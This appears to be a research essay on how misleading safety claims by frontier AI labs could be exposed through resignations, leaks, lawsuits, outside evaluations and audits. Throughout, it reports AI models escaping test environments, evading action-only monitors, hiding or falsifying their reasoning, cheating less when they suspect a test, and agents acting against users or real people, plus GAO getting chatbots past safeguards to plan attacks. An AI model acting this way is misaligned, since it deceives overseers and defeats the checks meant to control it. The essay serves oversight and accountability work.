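Staff who leave a frontier lab often join a rival. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that two very senior people had left two days apart, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Someone who worked on Google's models last year and is now at Anthropic may therefore be able to tell whether Google's latest model card is accurate.

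Staff can move to rival labs more easily in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, because state law has voided most non-compete agreements since the 19th century. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Anthropic's rivals had been using "strict noncompetes" to keep researchers, but a lab can hardly enforce one in California. DeepMind is based in London, where courts will uphold reasonable non-competes.

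The ban matters for exposure because it weakens a lab's hold over unhappy employees, who can quit and immediately join a competitor. But it doesn't affect confidentiality agreements or trade-secret law, so the new employer may learn a good deal that the public never does. Rival labs also have little reason to publish what they learn, since each has former staff who could expose it too. And a researcher known for exposing one lab may have a harder time getting hired by the others.

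### Facts and opinions in public resignations

A resignation can expose a misleading claim only if it includes details that others can check. Daniel Kokotajlo named a country, a year and a skipped review in his account of Microsoft's Bing test, and Microsoft eventually confirmed part of his account. The best-known resignations of 2026 included almost no details that could be checked.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. These are his opinions, but they are well informed.

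Coxon's most checkable claim was that those building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees largely backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

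This didn't expose a misrepresentation, because the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners later. He had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to flatter the company. But he had been there for only four months and would have seen only some of its work. He offered another judgement in October, when he told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

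Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August to join METR. The incidents he cited to explain his decision were already public. He said an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing" (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*), but gave no example of this happening. Still, Benton had seen both what happened inside a lab and what it published, so his view of how much outsiders miss deserves more weight than a commentator's.

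Josh Engels made the same move from Google DeepMind. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) says that both will investigate cases where AI systems stray from human instructions and want labs to be more open about such incidents. They may do more to expose misleading claims in their new jobs than they did with their statements, because they know what records a lab keeps and what to ask for.

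Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say what had happened. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which any user could see. Sreenivasan (2026) argued in *Is it Already too Late for the AI Whistleblowers?* that neither was really a whistleblower, because a whistleblower tells Congress how a company is misleading people or covering up harm.

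Some people who know specifics choose not to publish them. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He had given his Google colleagues the details but saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing them. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported some details of DeepMind's policy, including a six-month embargo on some papers. It also reported that studies that could reveal weaknesses in Google's products had become harder to publish.

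Confidentiality agreements probably explain part of this pattern, since departing staff can say that AI might kill everyone without breaking a contract but probably can't publish the score from an undisclosed test. Many may also have no false claim to reveal. Outsiders can't tell whether someone is held back by a contract or has nothing to reveal, so a resignation without checkable facts is better evidence of the mood inside a lab than of the accuracy of its system cards.

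### Two leaks from autumn 2026

*Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 26, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Many of the cases had not become public. The sources were anonymous, but their figure is the best indication so far of how many incidents the labs have not described individually.

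The number is informative but less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts to get past safeguards and tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm outside the labs. The number also doesn't necessarily contradict what the labs had published. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, released that week, reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial experiment. Labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so small percentages can add up to a very large count, and a reader of the card would have had trouble guessing the total.

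Some people at OpenAI had probably known about the scale of the problem for at least six weeks. By August 12, its security team had gone through billions of training and test runs and documented the Medicare breach.

The second leak concerned unreleased models. On November 24, *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that both labs had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. The most advanced models reportedly sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

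Parts of this were already public. Anthropic had revealed "Model 2" in an August 14 report, saying that staff used it heavily and that there were no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A few days earlier, a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". In September, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

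Nobody could have tested the new OpenAI model before August 28, so anything insiders learned from it was less than three months old when the story appeared. The general worry was at least 15 weeks old. A fair estimate is therefore that insiders had known the new information for between a few weeks and about three and a half months.

Secrets from the summer of 2026 have leaked much faster than those exposed in 2024. OpenAI's power to cancel former employees' equity stayed secret for at least 13 months, and the theft from its internal forum for at least 15. Secrets may now come out sooner because more staff are worried and more reporters are calling them. But the secrets from that summer are less than a year old, so the slower leaks are still to come.

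The November story had two dozen sources, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of one resentful employee. Neither company's published reply denied it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. But the story contained no test scores or documents, so outsiders can't check how much more powerful the models are or how often they deceive their monitors. The story revealed information that had not been public, but it didn't show that any particular published claim was false.

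### How labs limit access and look for leakers

OpenAI was already restricting information about sensitive projects in 2024, and it reportedly sped up its security work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, described "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they are cleared for. People working on the model later released as o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also introduced biometric access controls and kept systems offline unless it had approved an internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more thoroughly.

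OpenAI had good reasons for this, since it suspected DeepSeek of copying its models and could expect spies to try to steal more. But the same measures leave fewer people able to notice that a system card is wrong. A researcher inside one tent may know that a test went badly but not see the summary before its release, while the person writing the summary may see only the figures shared outside the tent.

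Projects that labs restrict to selected staff can still leak. Reuters reported on OpenAI's Strawberry project in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released it as o1. But the number of times a safety test failed is probably less likely to leak than the existence of a new model, because fewer people know it and it is less interesting to discuss.

When something leaks, OpenAI can reportedly search for the source with a version of ChatGPT that reads staff messages and documents. It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It would work best when only a few people knew the secret, and worst for a leak like the November story, since hundreds may have known the same things.

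OpenAI also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the company's board about security. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

### Documents that lawsuits bring out

A lawsuit can force a lab to hand over messages that employees would be afraid to leak. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Judges usually let companies keep most of this material confidential. The public sees a document only if someone files it publicly in court or a judge unseals it, and a settlement can end the case before either happens.

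Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The two cases have made public some of the most revealing documents about any frontier lab.

| Document | Written | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever's email about becoming less open | January 2016 | March 2024 | 8 years |
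| The founders' emails about who would control OpenAI | September 2017 | November 2024 | 7 years |
| Greg Brockman's private notes about the non-profit | November 2017 | January 2026 | 8 years |
| Sutskever's memo to directors about Sam Altman | Autumn 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years |

Lawsuits can reveal what a lab's leaders privately expected. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later Sutskever, its research director, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Outsiders saw OpenAI publish less over the years, but they couldn't have known that its leaders had expected this almost from the start. OpenAI released the email itself, within a week of Musk's first suit,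 because it also showed Musk agreeing.

Brockman's notes are more damaging. He wrote that it would have been a lie if the founders told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and then turned OpenAI into a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the notes out of context. Whoever is right, outsiders almost never see private notes like these about whether a promise was sincere.

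Sutskever's 52-page memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. It became public through Sutskever's testimony, though a reporter's book had described it slightly earlier, that spring. The testimony was better evidence because Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the memo.

Musk sued over OpenAI's mission and structure, so none of these documents concerns safety test results. Getting the logs behind a system card would require a lawsuit about the card, and only California's attorney general can sue under the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

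The attorneys general suing OpenAI are raising safety more directly. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. A court deciding who is right would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew about the risks and when.

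An earlier case against Meta suggests how long that may take. State attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, and 33 states filed a joint, heavily redacted complaint in October 2023. A fuller version, released a month later, quoted internal records from as far back as 2019 about children under 13 using Instagram. The oldest records were more than four years old when the public saw them, even though attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. If the OpenAI cases move at a similar pace, internal messages from ChatGPT's first years might come out in 2027 or 2028.

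### Can a lab full of worried staff keep a secret?

There is a good argument that a frontier lab can't keep a misleading safety claim secret. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Managers still at the labs now say in public that their employer's technology might kill everyone. Staff have friends at rival labs and at METR, and they can find another job within days. More than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates talked to reporters for a single news story.

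But staff who worry about AI are not necessarily willing to expose their employer. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who believe that no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes that has a moral reason to keep quiet about a misleading claim, since a scandal might help a less responsible company win. Staff with unvested shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet. That financial pressure may ease at Anthropic now that it has listed on the stock market, because staff who have sold their shares have less to lose.

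The disagreement is mostly about how many people know a given secret and how likely each is to reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it comes out within a year is over 99% if 1,000 people know, about 39% if 100 know, and about 6% if 12 know.

People influence each other, so exposure comes in bursts, and even a large group of witnesses can stay silent for a long time first. Several former OpenAI employees spoke up within weeks of one another in 2024, after the company withdrew its threat to their equity. Before that, everyone at a staff meeting had kept quiet about the 2023 breach for more than a year.

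Leakers also tend to talk about dangers and about leaders they distrust. Few would risk a career to report that a system card gave 99% where the test log had 96%. So the first argument is probably right about alarming facts that hundreds of employees know, which now seem to come out within months. The second argument is more convincing for misleading details known to a dozen people on one restricted project, which are also the details that would most often contradict a lab's written claims.

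Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a misleading safety claim. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that Karpathy would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up the research behind new models. A test that once needed ten engineers might soon need two, leaving eight fewer people who could tell a reporter about it. So far the labs' research staff have kept growing quickly, so the total number of potential witnesses has not fallen. AI agents also leave detailed logs of their work, which a court could order a lab to produce if the lab has kept them and somebody knows to ask.

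## Outside evaluations and audits of frontier labs

Employees know more than anyone else about whether a lab's claims are true, but they may lose their jobs if they speak out. An outside evaluator can publish bad news more safely but usually needs the lab's permission to see anything that customers can't. The table sorts outside checks by how much access the evaluator has.

| Access | What outsiders see | Claims they could contradict |
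|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | What any customer sees | Released-model claims |
| Testing before release | Unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | Released-model claims; a few process claims about testing |
| Reading internal records | Records and staff that the lab agrees to share | Process and internal claims within the agreed scope |
| Full audit | Whatever the auditors ask for | All four types, including some claims of intent |

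### Testing a released model

In spring 2026, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four did so within 12 hours. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave plans for attacking the electrical grid, one by drone and one with firearms. Safeguards triggered on every platform, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

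*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators tested the four platforms. They posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their first prompts, taken from published research, failed on all four platforms, so they improvised follow-ups based on each answer. To judge whether the plans were realistic, they consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity-industry official, looked for the suggested materials and visited suggested locations. They could not verify every step because of safety concerns and lack of time.

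GAO's result would contradict a claim that any of these products reliably refuses to help plan an attack, but not a claim about how often they refuse. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that only three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the answers were acceptable, yet the conversation as a whole gave GAO what it needed. A system card could report the 99% accurately and still mislead readers about what a persistent user could get.

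GAO did not say which platform produced which plan, so nobody can use the result to show that a particular lab made a false claim about explosives. It also published the findings in November, at least five months after the tests, and the companies replied that their products had since changed.

This kind of test needs no permission from the lab, which is its main advantage, but it can check only released-model claims.

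### Testing before release

An evaluator who tests a model before release may catch a false claim before customers rely on it. Between May and August 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and models without guardrails. Anthropic said it had given British and American government researchers access to its models at several stages of development.

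Models without guardrails let evaluators check two claims separately. A lab might say that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, or that the model has the knowledge but a filter blocks it. A customer who gets a refusal can't tell which is true.

Independent testers can also publish more detail about a result than a lab might choose to. AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, could get out of a simulated test environment without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. In the weakest environment, it succeeded 45% of the time when it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs, and a lab that wanted to reassure people could have published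 that figure alone.

Pre-release testers can't contradict much of what a lab says it did before or after their tests. The lab may change the model between testing and release, and the testers may not be free to publish their findings.

The public may not know what a government has agreed to test. On May 5, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deploying them. A week later, the details had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The tests may still have gone ahead as planned.

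Evaluators also make mistakes. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The pause left labs' claims about their models' most dangerous hacking abilities with one fewer outside check for several weeks.

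### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR went further than anyone had before in checking labs' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used AI agents.

METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would try to cause harm, and whether the labs' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

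A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. If Anthropic had claimed that its monitors could stop a misbehaving agent by watching only its actions, this test, which no customer could have run, would have contradicted the claim.

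The Frontier Risk Report is weaker evidence about what the labs left out. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found these in public documents, its own tests and private reports from companies. If a lab had kept an incident out of all three, METR would probably not have known. METR also relied on the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

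Findings like these go out of date quickly. The Frontier Risk Report covered February and March and came out on May 19, a week after OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. METR argues that evaluators should assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model when it goes on sale, which would at least shorten the gaps between checks.

Outsiders can also check a lab's documents against its internal records. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Readers of the public version can see that something is missing, but only someone with the full text can tell whether the cuts protect a secret or remove a fact that would change the conclusion.

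### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

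They worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them.

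The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, with the help of other AI agents. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

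OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. To avoid misleading readers, the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had not removed anything important without an explanation in the text. However, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100.

The extra visits improved the evidence a lot. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In drafts of their report, the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, they would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually read.

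The investigation produced good evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about OpenAI. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. For example, OpenAI told them that June 26 was the first time a model had gained administrator access to the internal system the agents used for messages. They had not checked this, so they reported it as OpenAI's statement. If OpenAI had misrepresented what its staff knew or did, this investigation would probably not have revealed it.

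### What the investigators and critics made of the terms

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and OpenAI very forthcoming. They also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies and the investigators knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions.

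That candour makes the report more credible, though it may still be somewhat softened. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on METR, but several labs have given it free access and computing credits for its research.

METR had published a higher standard in July, before the investigation began. It said outsiders should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data. METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner, which fairly describes this one.

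Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the AI systems that investigators had used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*). The investigators largely agreed. They had to rely on AI analysts because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and the analysts sometimes missed data or invented findings. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but said they might not have caught one.

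Chan also said that outsiders "can't trust [the labs] completely" on the safety of their models. Before the investigation, Brundage and colleagues had written that labs usually give evaluators access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can strongly influence what evaluators examine, when, and what they publish. These investigators published the terms of their access, which addresses the secrecy but not the labs' influence.

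OpenAI's next arrangement has some of the same limits. In November 2026, the non-profit Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing tests for problems such as deception. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says the access is not "employee-like", the phrase Altman used in September when he endorsed the idea.

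Transluce may study at least one internal model but may not publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The board could therefore learn from the pilot that an internal claim is false without the public finding out, which would not count as exposure.

### What a full audit could rule out

A full audit would let outsiders examine whatever they wanted, not only what the lab had agreed to show them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusion. The costs are rough estimates.

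| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company deliberately hides |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, samples of logs, and staff from several teams | Cherry-picked results; careless practices; broken rules in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
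| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; material misrepresentations | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

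If a lab ran five weapons tests and published only the four reassuring ones, a level 1 auditor would probably miss the fifth, because it would mostly take the lab's account of its testing at face value. Level 2 auditors would read samples of the logs and repeat some of the lab's tests, so they would have a decent chance of finding the fifth test unless the lab had deleted the records. Level 3 auditors could question anyone involved and read the messages about what to publish.

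Those messages could also contradict a lab's claims about what it intends to do. If a lab promised to pause development when a model became too dangerous, a level 3 auditor might find that its executives had already agreed never to pause.

None of the checks described so far comes close to level 3. The Transluce pilot and the OpenAI investigation had or will have some of the records that level 2 requires, but not the months of work it requires. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. However, the proposal lists what each level would miss, which makes it easier to trust.

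An audit can also be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Auditors might approve a lab's best-known product without examining a riskier internal model. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have covered few of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell. A lab might also change a product's filters or tools a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

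They also want auditors to assume the worst when a lab refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a lab with something to hide would benefit from refusing. At level 3 and above, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. Factory auditors in Gujarat reported much more truthfully under rules that included such a change, although the experiment could not isolate its effect.

### What the law requires and what labs have promised

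California's SB 53 targets misleading claims most directly. Its ban on misleading statements covers both catastrophic risk and how developers manage it, so it applies to many claims about processes and some about internal matters that customers could never check. But the ban gives a lab little reason to reveal an incident it has never mentioned.

SB 53 does not require an audit, and a lab could truthfully disclose that no outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments.

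Outside evaluation could still make the ban easier to enforce. If an evaluator tells a lab in writing that a figure is wrong and the lab publishes it anyway, the lab will struggle to claim the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. This also gives labs a reason not to invite evaluators who might tell them something inconvenient. That incentive is limited because the exemption requires a statement to be reasonable, which is harder to argue if the lab avoided obvious checks.

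In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so a compulsory audit could not find a misleading claim published in December 2026 until at least a year later. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether the auditors read test logs or only summaries of them.

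On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

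Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The promised auditor would check a company's controls, not whether its system cards are accurate, and would report to the board. A director who learned that a public claim was false could insist on a correction or keep quiet.

Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the skill to test one another's released models, but they can't read one another's internal records.

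The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give outsiders the most access of the four measures by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not need a lab's invitation to return, so they would have less reason than METR to soften a finding. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even once they started, the public would learn of a false claim only if the evaluators could publish their findings or someone leaked them.

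### Models that suspect a test

A lab and its evaluators can be honest and still publish a misleading result, because a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test for misaligned behaviour. The figure doesn't measure how often this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网 reported.

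A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

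Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect on its score, but correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose changed the score substantially in opposite directions.

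Nobody can therefore correct a published score just by assuming that the model behaved better than usual during the test. The score could be off in either direction, and the direction may depend on what the model infers the evaluators want.

One of the best reasons to trust a lab's figure is that an outsider got the same one, but this reason is weaker when the model can recognise tests. Suppose a lab reports that its model cheats in 7% of runs, and an evaluator repeats the test and also gets 7%. If the model recognised both tests, the agreement shows that the lab reported its result accurately, but not that customers will see the same behaviour.

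Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that it doesn't. AISI found that newer models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though it did not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

Tests that look like real use should help. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary subscribers, which gave the models fewer signs of an evaluation than a standard benchmark would. Records of real use are better still, but labs hold them and have privacy reasons not to share them widely. Outsiders may therefore still have to rely on the labs to learn whether a test score reflects real behaviour.

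A lab that doesn't know about such a gap has made an honest mistake, but one that has measured a large gap and publishes only the flattering score has misled its readers by omission. OpenAI has published its comparison, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness in explaining what its tests can and can't show. Disclosures like these give outsiders a reason to ask other labs for the same comparison.

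## Estimating the chance and speed of exposure for each type of claim

Together, labs' short record and the indirect corporate evidence support only rough estimates of how often misleading safety claims are exposed. Simple mathematics can turn these estimates into the chance that a claim is exposed by a given date.

### How long a group can keep a secret

The best-known formula for the life of a secret comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which argued that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have fallen apart long ago. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance, r, of revealing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that it has come out after t years is roughly:

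P(t) = 1 − exp(−Nrt)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Nrt is the expected number of leaks over the whole period, and exp(−Nrt) is the chance of no leaks. Doubling either the number of people or how likely each is to talk would halve the expected wait.

Grimes's version replaces Nr with 1 − (1 − r)^N, the chance of at least one leak in a year. This can't exceed one, so exposure takes longer for very large groups than under the simpler formula. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, the chance of exposure reaches 95% after 3.7 years under Grimes's version and 1.8 years under the simpler one. For a hundred people or fewer, the two give almost the same answer at the leak rates discussed here.

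To estimate r, Grimes used three real secrets that insiders exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Yearly chance that one person reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated after penicillin became available | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
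| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest. If 1,000 people know a secret, the chance that it comes out within ten years is 4% at the lowest rate (PRISM) and 91% at the highest (FBI).

Grimes deliberately kept the leak-rate estimates low, for example by counting everyone who worked at the NSA. This was cautious when arguing that a giant hoax would have leaked, but it isn't cautious for AI labs, because a rate that is too low understates the chance that their secrets will be exposed.

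OpenAI's exit agreements provide a rough comparison. About 500 people had reportedly signed them, and the arrangement stayed secret for at least 13 months. From these figures, Grimes's method gives a chance of about 1 in 780, or 0.13%, that a given person will reveal the secret in a year. That is five times the FBI rate but well below the 0.5% used earlier to illustrate how the chance of a leak depends on the number of people who know. At 0.13%, the chance of exposure within two years is 92% if 1,000 people know, 23% if 100 know and 3% if 12 know. One case can't establish a general rate, but this one suggests that Grimes's two lowest figures are far too low for a frontier lab.

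### Problems with the formula

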